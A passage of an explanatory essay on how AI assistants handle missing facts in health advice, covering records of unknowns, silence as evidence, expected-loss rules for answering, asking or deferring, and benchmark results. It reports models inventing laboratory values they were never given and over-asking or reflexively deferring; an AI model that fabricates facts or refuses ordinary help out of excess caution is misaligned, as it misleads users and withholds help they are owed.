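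The instructions to the judge also account for some of the drop. For context-aware ratings, the judge could score one point lower for a highly vulnerable user and one point higher for a user with low vulnerability. One point is half of the fall from 5 to 3 and about the size of the gap that remained after five facts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella adopted the same rule, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it seems.

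The rule can't explain everything, because it didn't apply to the judge's scores for likelihood of harm, severity of harm and quality of the warnings in the ChatGPT study. All three got worse when the judge saw the profile, with likelihood rising by 0.55 to 0.73 points. But the judge had to look for vulnerabilities in the profile before scoring, which may have made it more likely to find danger. A simple check would be to give the judge a stranger's profile. If the ratings fell nearly as much, most of the drop would be due to the instructions.

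The judge may also have applied some profiles to the wrong person. Only 46–64% of the health conversations were clearly about the user's own health, but the judge had to assess whether the advice was safe for the user. If a user asks what their mother can take for a headache, the user's own stomach ulcer is irrelevant.

Even a perfect rating would measure risk, not harm. Nobody knows whether the user in India lifted the weights, or what happened if they did. When a chatbot in the Oxford trial mentioned a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time or more. Real users may ignore dangerous advice just as often, so 44.9% is not a reliable measure of how many conversations hurt someone.

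## Keeping a record of what is not known

An assistant that doesn't know whether a child wakes easily still has to reply, and the easiest reply to write is one that suits a typical child. In the fever example, the 1% risk of serious infection was an average that matched no individual child's risk. Advice for the average child is usually right, so the mistake of assuming that a child is typical is hard to notice.

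One way to avoid it is to keep a record of the missing facts. A builder could have the model write the record in working notes before each reply and update it after each message.

### Building the record

The assistant first lists the facts that could change its advice, which are far fewer than the facts it could ask about. For a two-year-old with a fever, the exact temperature can go near the bottom of the list, because NICE advises clinicians in its fever guideline not to judge how ill a child is from temperature alone, except in young babies.

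Each fact then gets a status. A fact is *known* if the assistant has it from a source other than the user's word, such as the product's clock or a linked laboratory result. It is *reported* if the user typed it, *inferred* if the assistant worked it out from something else, and *unknown* otherwise. In a text-only chat, almost nothing about the child is *known*.

The assistant also notes what kind of fact is missing, who could supply it, which values are still possible, and what it would advise for each. For the parent's message, the record might look like this.

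| Fact | Status | Values still possible | Kind, and who could supply it | How it changes the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Reported: two | Two | Already supplied by the parent | A young baby would need to be seen much sooner |
| Parent is with the child now | Inferred from the wording | With her, or at work and worrying | Undisclosed; the parent | If not, whoever is with her has to check her |
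| How easily she wakes | Unknown; "a bit sleepy" fits both | Easily, or hardly at all | Undisclosed; the parent | Hard to wake: emergency help now |
| Breathing | Unknown | Normal, or skin sucking in at the ribs | Checkable; the parent, by lifting her top | Sucking in: emergency help now |
| Drinking and wet nappies | Unknown | Normal to almost none | Undisclosed; the parent | Almost none: see someone today |
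| Temperature | Reported only as "fever" | Normal to very high | Checkable; the parent, with a thermometer | Little on its own at this age |
| Chest sounds | Unknown | Clear, or crackles | Examination-only; a clinician | Could change the treatment if she is coughing or breathing fast |
| Vaccinations | Unknown | Complete, or some missing | Institutional; the surgery | Missing ones: more reason to have her seen |

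The "inferred" label matters because the assistant can easily start treating an inference as a fact as the conversation goes on. If it assumes in its first reply that the parent is at home, it may consider this settled by the fourth, although nobody said so. With the label, the assistant can drop the assumption when the parent mentions a babysitter.

The record's main weakness is that it leaves out facts nobody thought to list. The professionals in Kempermann and colleagues' study hardly agreed on which details mattered most for questions about drinking and other risky habits, so a model's list will sometimes be wrong too. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee a good reply, since the model can write "unknown" in its notes and still give advice suited to an average child. A builder therefore has to check the replies as well as the notes.

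### Saying which answer holds when

The assistant can take much of its reply from the last column of the table. If the child wakes properly, breathes comfortably and is drinking, the parent can probably care for her at home and keep checking. If she is hard to wake, or the skin sucks in at her ribs, the parent should call for emergency help now. In a *conditional answer* like this, the assistant explains how its advice depends on the missing fact.

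The conditions in a conditional answer should be things the user can observe. "If this is meningitis, go to hospital" is true but doesn't help a parent who can't tell whether it is meningitis. In the Oxford trial, participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right diagnosis from the chatbot's suggestions. An answer that depends on the diagnosis would require users to make the same choice.

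Conditional answers work especially well when the unknown fact has only two possible values. In the Indian tax example, a reply that gave one figure for residents and another for non-residents would have been right for everybody and only one line longer.

The approach fails with eight unknowns. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 256 combinations, and no parent will read that many. The assistant has to choose the few unknowns that matter most, which depends partly on how bad it would be to get each one wrong.

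### Reading silence as "no"

The most common error in such a record is marking a symptom as absent because the user didn't mention it. The sudden headache from the Oxford trial illustrates this, though all the numbers here are invented. Suppose 2,000 people tell an assistant they have a terrible headache. One hundred of them have bleeding around the brain, and the headache came on suddenly for 90 of those. The other 1,900 have something else, and the headache came on suddenly for 190 of them.

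Now suppose that only half of the people with a sudden headache say it was sudden, and that nobody with a gradual one mentions how it began. Most of the 2,000 then say nothing about the onset:

| | Bleeding | No bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, but not mentioned | 45 | 95 |
| Gradual, and not mentioned | 10 | 1,710 |
| Total who say nothing | 55 | 1,805 |

Among the people who say nothing, the risk of bleeding is 55 in 1,860, or about 3%. An assistant that reads silence as "gradual" would use only the second row, which gives 10 in 1,720, or about 0.6%. It would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

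The general formula is:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − *m* × *s*) ÷ (1 − *m* × *f*)

Here *s* is the share of people with the condition who have the symptom, *f* is the share of people without the condition who have the symptom, and *m* is the share of people with the symptom who mention it. If everyone with the symptom mentions it, *m* is 1 and silence is as informative as a "no". As *m* falls towards 0, the ratio approaches 1, where the assistant learns nothing from silence. In the headache example, the ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.58, compared with 0.11 for a headache that really was gradual.

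Silence would be even weaker evidence if people with gradual headaches sometimes said that the pain came on gradually. If half of them did, the silent group would contain 50 people with bleeding and 950 without, so the risk would be 5%, the same as the starting risk.

The true value of *m* surely varies by symptom. About half of the first messages in the Oxford transcripts were incomplete, so a value of a half isn't absurd, but that count covers any missing information, not one particular symptom. If *m* is a half in the fever example, the risk is about 0.8% for a child whose parent says nothing about waking, compared with 0.6% if the parent says she wakes easily.

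The record should separate "not asked", "asked but not answered" and "denied". A user who answers four questions and skips the one about alcohol may have overlooked it or may be avoiding it. A denial is only the user's report, and sometimes it is weak evidence. Many people who die by suicide denied having suicidal thoughts beforehand.

### Why the assistant is unsure

An assistant may be unsure because it lacks general knowledge, such as the right dose of an unusual medicine. It can look that up. Sometimes nobody knows the answer, as with how much a parent's worry should raise the estimated risk of serious infection, and the assistant can only say so.

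The assistant may instead know the medicine well but lack a fact about the patient, such as whether the child is drinking fluids. It might learn this by asking the parent, but not by searching the web.

The user cannot answer some other questions, such as what a stethoscope would pick up or whether the child will be worse by tomorrow morning. The first may call for an examination and the second for safety-netting.

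A single confidence figure hides these differences. Suppose an assistant is 90% confident that a child can safely stay at home. Perhaps one in ten such children gets worse whatever their parents report, and no question would help. Or perhaps 85 in 100 are drinking normally, and home care is right for 99% of those, while the other 15 are not, and it is right for only 40% of them. The average is still about 90%:

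0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.40 ≈ 0.90

In that case, one question about drinking would move the figure to 99% or 40%, so the assistant has a good reason to ask it. The other 90% figure gives no such reason, though both could be perfectly calibrated.

### Leaving belief undivided

*InfoGatherer* (2026) describes a system that keeps some of this information. The system uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework from the 1960s and 1970s in which belief can be assigned to a set of answers without being divided among them. For example, a cough and sore throat might support "flu or COVID" without favouring either.

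The next table uses three possible causes from the paper's example, with invented numbers. In the left column, the assistant has little evidence. In the right column, it has specific evidence for each cause, and the evidence conflicts.

| Belief placed on | Little evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Flu | 0 | 0.35 |
| COVID | 0 | 0.35 |
| Flu or COVID | 0.50 | 0 |
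| Any of the three | 0.30 | 0 |

To get ordinary probabilities, the system divides each set's belief equally among its members. In the left column, flu gets half of 0.50 and a third of 0.30, which makes 0.35. COVID also gets 0.35, and allergy gets 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. The right column gives the same probabilities, so an assistant that stored only the probabilities could not tell the two situations apart.

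InfoGatherer measures the difference by splitting its uncertainty into two parts. *Nonspecificity* is high when belief rests on large sets of answers, and *discord* is high when belief is spread over competing answers. With base-2 logarithms, nonspecificity is about 1.6 in the left column and 0 in the right, while discord is similar in both, at about 1.5 and 1.6. The system first asks questions that should reduce nonspecificity, and once that is low, it asks questions that should reduce discord.

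The beliefs come from reference documents and the user's answers. A language model reads a passage and decides which answers it supports. If the passage is vague, the model assigns belief to the full set of possible answers. When two sources contradict each other, the system moves the conflicting belief to the full set too. This prevents false certainty but loses information. If one passage points entirely to flu and another entirely to COVID, the result is the same as having no passage. A builder would want to store the sources alongside the beliefs, because "two guidelines disagree" and "no guideline covers this" call for different replies.

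The researchers tested the system on medical and legal exam questions with facts removed, using a simulated client who could supply them. They also tested a version that stored ordinary probabilities and treated all values as equally likely when the documents gave none. The version that left belief undivided did better in all four comparisons and needed slightly fewer turns. With GPT-5-nano, it raised the share of correct answers from 61.3% to 66.5% in law and from 67.5% to 69.3% in medicine. With Qwen3 32B, the gains were 6.4 and 3.9 points.

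However, building an explicit structure from documents and choosing questions by their expected value seem to matter much more than the choice of mathematics. GPT-5-nano got 17.1% of the legal questions right when it simply decided at each turn whether to ask or answer. The version with ordinary probabilities scored 44 points higher, and the full system added another 5 points, or about 11 of the 211 questions.

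Unlike a parent's message, these exam questions came with a list of possible answers, one of which was correct. Without such a list, the assistant may never consider the true cause, and neither method would assign any belief to it. The Oxford trial suggests that real users are also likely to answer less helpfully than the simulated client.

### Why more history can hide a gap

An assistant with a long history has more facts, but it may be worse at noticing which ones are missing. In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) turned the hospital records of 385 patients into artificial conversations between patient and clinician over several visits, then asked four models 1,500 questions about laboratory results and medicines that the conversations didn't mention. The correct answer to every question was that there wasn't enough information.

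The table shows the share of these questions that each model abstained on. The timeline replaces the conversation with a table of events arranged by visit.

| Model | Last visit only | Full history | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 75% | 44% |

All four models abstained less with the full history than with the last visit alone. Part of the gap arose because the scoring program missed some long-winded admissions of ignorance. With more lenient scoring, the average gap shrank from 16 points to 9.

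Wang and colleagues found that the models' main error was inventing a value, which accounted for about 54% of the genuine failures with the full history. Borrowing a result from the wrong visit was less common, even though a longer history offers more results to confuse. Perhaps a model that has seen five kidney results can easily produce a plausible sixth. A detailed history may also make it seem likely that it contains the answer. The study didn't test these explanations.

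A simpler explanation is that a gap is easier to see in a short text. To establish that potassium isn't mentioned, a model given one visit has to check only that visit, while a model given the full history has to check every visit. Many of the benchmark's other questions concerned earlier visits, so a model that saw only the last one had good reason to abstain often. But it did worse on questions that had an answer. When asked for a specific laboratory value, the models got 12–16% right with the last visit and 78–84% with the full history. A program that always abstained would score 100% on the 1,500 questions and be useless, so these results don't justify withholding the history.

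The timeline gave the best results for finding laboratory values, at 89–92%, but the models abstained less with it than with the full conversation. A timeline lists what happened, so it has no rows for what nobody measured. A neat table of known facts could well make an assistant more confident without making it better at noticing gaps, so the record needs rows for unknown facts too.

Shortening a history can also remove the reason a fact matters. In a smaller test, the researchers inserted a sentence in which a physician linked a finding to a diagnosis, then had software condense the conversation into a summary or a set of stored memories. The condensed versions usually kept the laboratory result but lost the link, and the models recovered at most 1 of the 19 links. An assistant that remembers a low blood count but not the doctor's explanation may ask a question the user has already answered,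 or supply its own explanation.

The models are now old, and the artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones. A builder could still easily test a current assistant in the same way, by asking it about something its stored history doesn't contain. The builder could also require the assistant to point to the passage behind each "known" or "reported" fact, and to mark the fact unknown if it can't find one.

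### What developers' own rules ask for

*Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, names limited knowledge of the context in which a model is deployed as one cause of unsafe or unhelpful behaviour. An online guide to the document, also called *Claude’s Constitution*, lists calibration as part of honesty and quotes a warning that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm. An assistant would therefore fall short of the constitution's aims if it responded to every gap in its knowledge with "please see a doctor", or if it ignored those gaps.

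OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, changed twice in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That clarification is relevant to facts that users report, such as a statement that their pension has no guaranteed income.

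The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as including being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand people's intentions and preferences.

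Intentions and preferences are only part of what the assistant may not know. The parent of the feverish child has a clear intention, but the assistant lacks a fact about the child. Care, another of the five values, comes closer to covering this because it includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Under the version from OpenAI (2025), the assistant was to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. If that instruction also covered assumptions about the user's circumstances, it would be close to the first step of the record.

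An assistant can be truthful about its uncertainty without being helpful. "I could be wrong, as I'm not a doctor" is honest, but it applies to every feverish child, and the parent doesn't learn what to check. It is far more useful to say "I don't know how easily she wakes, and if she's hard to wake she needs emergency help now."

Worked examples could teach a model the difference, but only if they are hard. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. In a useful example, the standard advice would be right for 95 users in 100, and the message wouldn't reveal whether the user was one of the other five.

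## Choosing whether to answer, ask or defer

An assistant that knows which fact is missing must still choose whether to answer, ask the user or defer to someone else. Asking about everything would tire users, and sending everyone to a doctor would lead many healthy people to make unnecessary visits. The right choice depends on the risk and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Comparing expected losses

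Suppose that missing a serious illness does 100 units of harm. A visit to a doctor always prevents that harm, but the journey, the wait and the use of the doctor's time together count as 2 units. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The *expected loss* of an action is its average loss over many people with the same risk. If the risk of serious illness is *p*, telling people to stay at home has an expected loss of 100*p*. Deferring has an expected loss of 2 whatever the risk. These losses are equal when *p* is 2%, so an assistant that can't ask anything should answer below 2% and defer above it.

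The assistant can also ask a yes-or-no question, which counts as a loss of 0.1 for the time and patience it takes. 80% of people with the illness would say yes (the question's sensitivity), and 90% of people without it would say no (its specificity). A yes multiplies the odds of illness by 8, and a no by about 0.22.

Among 10,000 people with a risk of 1%, 100 are ill. If the assistant tells everyone to stay at home, it misses all 100, at a cost of 10,000, or 1.0 per person. Sending everyone to a doctor costs 2.0 per person. If the assistant asks everyone the question first, the questions cost 1,000. The 80 ill people and 990 healthy people who say yes go to a doctor, which costs 2,140, and the 20 ill people who say no stay at home, which costs 2,000. The total is 5,140, or 0.51 per person, about half the cost of telling everyone to stay at home.

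The table gives the expected loss per person at four levels of risk, assuming that the assistant takes the cheaper action after the reply.

| Risk | Answer | Ask | Defer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | Answer |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.51 | 2.00 | Ask |
| 5% | 5.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | Ask |
| 20% | 20.00 | 2.10 | 2.00 | Defer |

At a risk of 0.1%, even a yes raises the risk to only 0.8%. That is still below 2%, so the assistant would give the same advice after either reply and has no reason to ask. At a risk of 20%, even a no lowers the risk to only 5.3%, so the person needs a doctor either way and the assistant should defer at once.

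In between, the assistant would defer after a yes and answer after a no. The expected loss of asking is then:

0.1 + 2 × [0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)] + 100 × 0.2*p* = 0.3 + 21.4*p*

This is less than 100*p* when the risk is above about 0.4%, and less than 2 when the risk is below about 7.9%, so asking is the best choice when the risk is between those two figures.

A question may not be worth asking even if the answer could change what the assistant does. When the risk is 0.3%, a yes would raise it to 2.4% and the assistant would defer. But few people would say yes, and most of those would be healthy, so the answer would reduce the expected loss by only about 0.04 per person, less than the 0.1 that asking would add.

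Doctors have had a version of this rule since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In the paper, a doctor can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. Pauker and Kassirer derived two threshold probabilities and recommended testing only between them. In the example here, with the question in place of the test and the visit in place of the treatment, the thresholds are 0.4% and 7.9%.

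Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) offers a simpler rule from pattern recognition, where a program can refuse to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of *c*, the program should choose a class only when it assigns that class a probability above 1 − *c*. The loss from a visit is 2% of the loss from a missed illness, so *c* is 0.02, and the assistant should tell someone they aren't seriously ill only if it is more than 98% sure, which matches the earlier 2% threshold. Chow's rule tells a program when to abstain, but it has no option to ask, and it assigns refusal the same loss whoever takes over afterwards.

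Under either rule, the assistant often doesn't need an exact probability. Once it knows the risk is well above 7.9%, working out whether it is 20% or 60% won't change the decision to defer.

### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which a reply is expected to reduce the loss, before subtracting the loss that asking adds. At a risk of 1%, the question reduces the loss from 1.0 to 0.41, so its value is 0.59, or 0.49 after subtracting the 0.10 that asking adds. The value is highest, at 1.37, when the risk is exactly 2%, because answering and deferring are then equally good and any evidence makes one better than the other.

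How much a question helps a decision is different from how much it reduces uncertainty. An assistant may not know whether a healthy adult has a cold or mild flu, and one test might settle it. But if the advice is rest and fluids either way, the result wouldn't help the decision. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that when an assistant can act, a reply can also be valuable because it gives permission, for example to send a form.

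Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), and turn it into a method for language models. The model estimates how likely each possible situation is, predicts how the user might reply to each candidate question, and works out the best action after each reply. It asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, or stops asking if no question is worth that burden.

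In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched or beat the best simpler method in 18 of 20 conditions. The tasks were guessing animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor–patient chats, choosing flights and shopping online. One simpler method was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a set level. The best level was 90% when the penalty for each question was small and 50% when it was large, so a builder would have to reset the level whenever the penalty changed.

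In the combined animal and diagnosis task, the method also kept asking questions when the penalty for each one was so high that asking nothing scored better. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use the method for health advice.

An assistant that treats a user's reply as only yes or no will underestimate how useful it is to ask. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the threshold approach leads to too little testing when it reduces a graded test result to positive or negative.

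The same applies to a parent's reply. Suppose the people who said no in the example could instead say "wakes at once" or "a bit slow to wake". If 5% of the ill and 70% of the healthy wake at once, that reply lowers a 20% risk to 1.8%, below the 2% threshold. The expected loss would then be 1.96 for asking and 2.00 for deferring, so the question would be just worth asking at a risk where a yes-or-no question was useless.

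### When the circumstances change

The next table shows how the thresholds move when one thing about the example changes.

| Situation | Answer below | Ask between | Defer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4% | 0.4% and 7.9% | 7.9% |
| One user in ten leaves without replying | 0.4% | 0.4% and 5.9% | 5.9% |
| The user can only guess | 1.7% | 1.7% and 2.1% | 2.1% |
| No useful question exists | 2% | Never | 2% |
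| A visit costs 20 | 3.2% | 3.2% and 53% | 53% |

Some users will close the chat when they get a question instead of advice. If one in ten does so and stays at home without help, asking becomes a worse choice for people at higher risk. The assistant can reduce this danger by putting the most urgent advice in the same message as the question.

When only an examination can establish the deciding fact, the user can at best guess. If 30% of ill people and 20% of healthy people would guess yes, as in the table, asking makes sense at almost no level of risk. At a risk of 1%, the assistant should now answer, and the loss rises from 0.51 to 1.0. At 5%, it should defer, and the loss rises from 1.37 to 2.0. Users are worse off at both levels because nobody can easily tell the ill from the healthy.

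The burden of a visit might be 20 for someone who lives hours from a clinic, would lose a day's pay, or has to pay the doctor. The assistant should then ask a person with a 20% risk the question it would have skipped before, because a "no" lowers the risk to 5.3%, which is now too low to justify the trip. Unfortunately, under this rule, the harder it is for someone to get care, the more risk they have to accept. A builder who finds that unacceptable can leave fees out of the calculation, but the user still has to pay them. It would be better to find the user a cheaper option, such as a free nurse line.

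If nobody can see the patient, the assistant has to choose what to advise for care at home. Suppose the options are ordinary rest or having a relative sit up all night to watch the patient, which is a burden of 3 and prevents half of the loss. Watching is worthwhile above a risk of 6%. If the risk starts at 1%, a yes to the original question would raise it to 7.5% and change the advice, but the reply would be worth only 0.08, less than the burden of asking. The question was clearly worth asking when a doctor was available, but it isn't here, because the assistant has so little to offer the people who say yes.

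### When the risk estimate is too low

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows the true risk. Suppose instead that it estimates the risk at 0.3% when it is really 3%. It answers, with a real loss of 3.0, when asking would have reduced the loss to 0.94. If it makes the opposite error, estimating 3% when the risk is 0.3%, it asks an unnecessary question and adds only about 0.06 to the loss. An assistant whose estimates are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high should therefore lean towards asking.

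Asking also protects against a wrong probability estimate, as long as the estimate and the true probability both fall in the range where asking is best. An assistant that estimates 1% when the true probability is 5% still asks, and then does the right thing after either reply.

A builder can partly correct estimates that are consistently too low. If a review of past cases shows that 1 in 50 people whose risk the assistant put at 0.2% were seriously ill, the builder can apply the 2% threshold by setting it at 0.2% for the assistant's estimates. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, recommend setting thresholds from reviewed cases because most of the models they tested ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The correction works only while the ranking remains good and the error stays about the same.

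A single lower threshold also corrects only for the average error. If the estimates are low because the assistant reads silence as "no", they are too low mainly for people who leave things out, and lowering the threshold for everyone would also send many people who gave full answers to the doctor. Separate thresholds may help with some of this. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

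Another option is to improve the probabilities themselves. *CURA* (2026) describes a way to recalibrate models that predict risk from hospital notes. The method substantially reduced false reassurance.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources. The system's probabilities were least reliable for critical conditions, and its designers chose to show clinicians a ranked list with severity labels instead of relying on them. A ranked list is sensible for a clinician who will make the decision, but an assistant can't compare a rank with a 2% threshold. The assistant needs at least a rough probability, or reviewed cases showing what happened to people with a similar rank.

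### When the doctor can be wrong

The visit in the example always prevents the loss, but real doctors miss things. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, in which a model learns when to pass a case to a human by taking into account how often the human is wrong. In the paper's example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would refuse those cases. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient may be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Chow's rule is the special case of learning to defer in which the human does equally well on every case.

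If a doctor misses 10% of serious illnesses, the expected loss from deferring is 2 + 10*p*, and the range in which the assistant should ask hardly changes, ending at 8.8% instead of 7.9%. If a phone consultation missed half of them and the fixed loss were still 2, the expected loss would be 2 + 50*p*. An assistant choosing only between answering and deferring should then defer when *p* is above 4% instead of 2%.

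In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer if the human is at least as likely as the model to be right. The human may be right more often because they have information the model lacks, as when a doctor can examine the patient.

For a rare and serious illness, however, comparing how often the assistant and the doctor are right is a bad way to decide whether to defer. Suppose the risk is 3%. An assistant that always says "not serious" is right 97% of the time. A doctor who detects 90% of the ill and correctly clears 95% of the healthy is right slightly less than 95% of the time, so the assistant wouldn't defer and would miss every ill person. With the losses from the example, the average loss is 3.0 for answering and 2.3 for deferring, or 2.4 if each of the doctor's false alarms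 adds another 2. Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general form that allows for different losses and for the burden of consulting the human. A builder of a health assistant would need that form.

Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together. A model with limited capacity can then specialize in cases the human finds hard and defer to the human on cases they handle well.

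Human error rates also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. That means more false alarms, but not necessarily more missed cancers. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the human's recent accuracy and defers less when it drops. The system beat others that assume a constant error rate, though the experts in the experiments were simulated.

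A hospital could use such a system for an assistant that always refers patients to the same few nurses. A general-purpose assistant usually doesn't know which doctor the user will see or what the doctor finds, so it has no record to learn from. It can still use rough differences between services, such as that a visit is better than a phone call when the decision depends on a visible sign.

### How three models chose

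Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models distinguish between answering, asking and deferring. They created 200 states by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients from a diagnostic dataset. In each state, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer to a clinician. The models were not told how much evidence was hidden. A model that asked received a list of the hidden items, chose one, and then had to diagnose or defer.

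| Model | Diagnosed at once | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states, so users with the same symptoms could get a diagnosis, a question or a referral, depending on the product they use. Yang and Wu ran GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched off and left the other two models on their default settings, which may explain some of the disagreement.

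When all the evidence was visible, Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it diagnosed 44 of the same 50 patients, 35 of them correctly, so it often had enough evidence to make the right diagnosis. Asking for more isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because a doctor might also want a test that the record doesn't contain.

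Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen chose useful questions. For each of the 105 times it asked a question while something was still hidden, they compared the item it chose with one picked at random. Qwen gave 71 diagnoses after its own choice, 46 of them right, and 60 after the random item, 40 of them right. Choosing the question therefore led to 11 more diagnoses, 6 right and 5 wrong. The increase in diagnoses was statistically borderline, and the increase in correct diagnoses could easily be chance.

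An assistant should become more willing to answer after a reply only if the reply also makes its answer more likely to be right. When Qwen gave a diagnosis, it was right about as often after chosen items (65%) as after random ones (67%). Perhaps the act of asking made Qwen more willing to answer, or perhaps one more fact was too little to settle these cases.

The comparison with plain abstention, which covered only Qwen, tests whether separating asking from deferring improves decisions.

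| Outcome in 200 states | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With three options, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses by deferring or diagnosing correctly, but it also no longer made 43 of its 105 correct ones. It still made 30 wrong diagnoses, at least 12 of them in states where it had previously been right or had abstained. When all the evidence was visible, wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2, but mostly because Qwen asked for evidence that didn't exist.

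Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty given to each outcome. If the penalty is 100 for a wrong diagnosis, 2 for a case without a diagnosis and 0.1 for a question, the total is 3,326 with two options and about 3,197 with three. If the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is only 20, the two-option version is better, with a total of 766 against 797. Both comparisons depend on a difference of two wrong diagnoses, which could easily be due to chance.

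The dataset gives the correct diagnosis for each patient but not the correct action for each state, so these results can't show which model chose best. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes Ask2Decide, a benchmark that avoids this problem for planning tasks. The benchmark computes how much worse a plan could turn out if a fact stays unknown, and includes control facts that wouldn't change the plan.

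Some evidence also suggests that models commit too early. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models and three clinicians read triage conversations in stages and could assign an urgency level or wait for more. On a sample of 50 conversations, the clinicians tended to wait longer and agreed almost perfectly with the correct level. The best model scored 0.295 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Waiting longer might not have helped the models much, since they also had trouble using later evidence.

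### Whether anyone can state the costs

Cost-based rules require someone to put a number on how bad a missed illness or a wasted visit would be, and in practice hardly anyone can. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes this objection and suggests instead limiting how often a program refuses.

But a limit on refusals also implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a builder lets an assistant defer 5% of its users, starting with those at highest risk, and the last person to qualify has a 4% risk of illness. The assistant then behaves as though missing an illness were 24 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. In a bad flu season, the last person to qualify might have a 10% risk, and the ratio would fall to 9 even though nobody had decided that missed illnesses mattered less.

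Any fixed threshold converts into a ratio in the same way:

threshold = cost of an unnecessary visit ÷ (cost of an unnecessary visit + cost of a missed illness)

Here the harm of a missed illness means the extra harm compared with sending the person to a doctor. In the main example this is 100 − 2 = 98, so the ratio is 49 to 1 and the threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 98), or 2%. An assistant that always sends people to a doctor acts as though no number of wasted visits could outweigh one missed illness.

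Yamin and colleagues tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning, on 1,248 versions of triage cases written by doctors. For each version, they asked the model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what it recommended. They then found the ratio that best explained the recommendations. Without instructions on how to weigh errors, the ratios varied widely between models and changed with the level of reasoning. A builder who does not choose a ratio therefore gets one that depends on the model and its reasoning level.

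Stating the ratio in plain language usually helped. GPT-5.4 followed it closely, while Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not as far as instructed. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly moved with reasoning switched off.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) found something similar in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* when they presented the same trade-off to models as a threshold, a pair of penalties or a bet. The most capable models' decisions mostly followed a single underlying probability estimate, and the probabilities those models stated were a fairly good measure of it. This makes a model's decisions more predictable, but the estimate can still be wrong.

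Older and smaller models did much worse. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four of them descriptions of 768 patients and varied the stated severity of missing diabetes and of a false alarm. The models' internal activity reflected both the patient's risk and which error was worse. Yet the output shifted in the right direction and order as the stated severity increased in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. A builder should therefore test whether a model follows the stated severity of each error, or apply the threshold outside the model.

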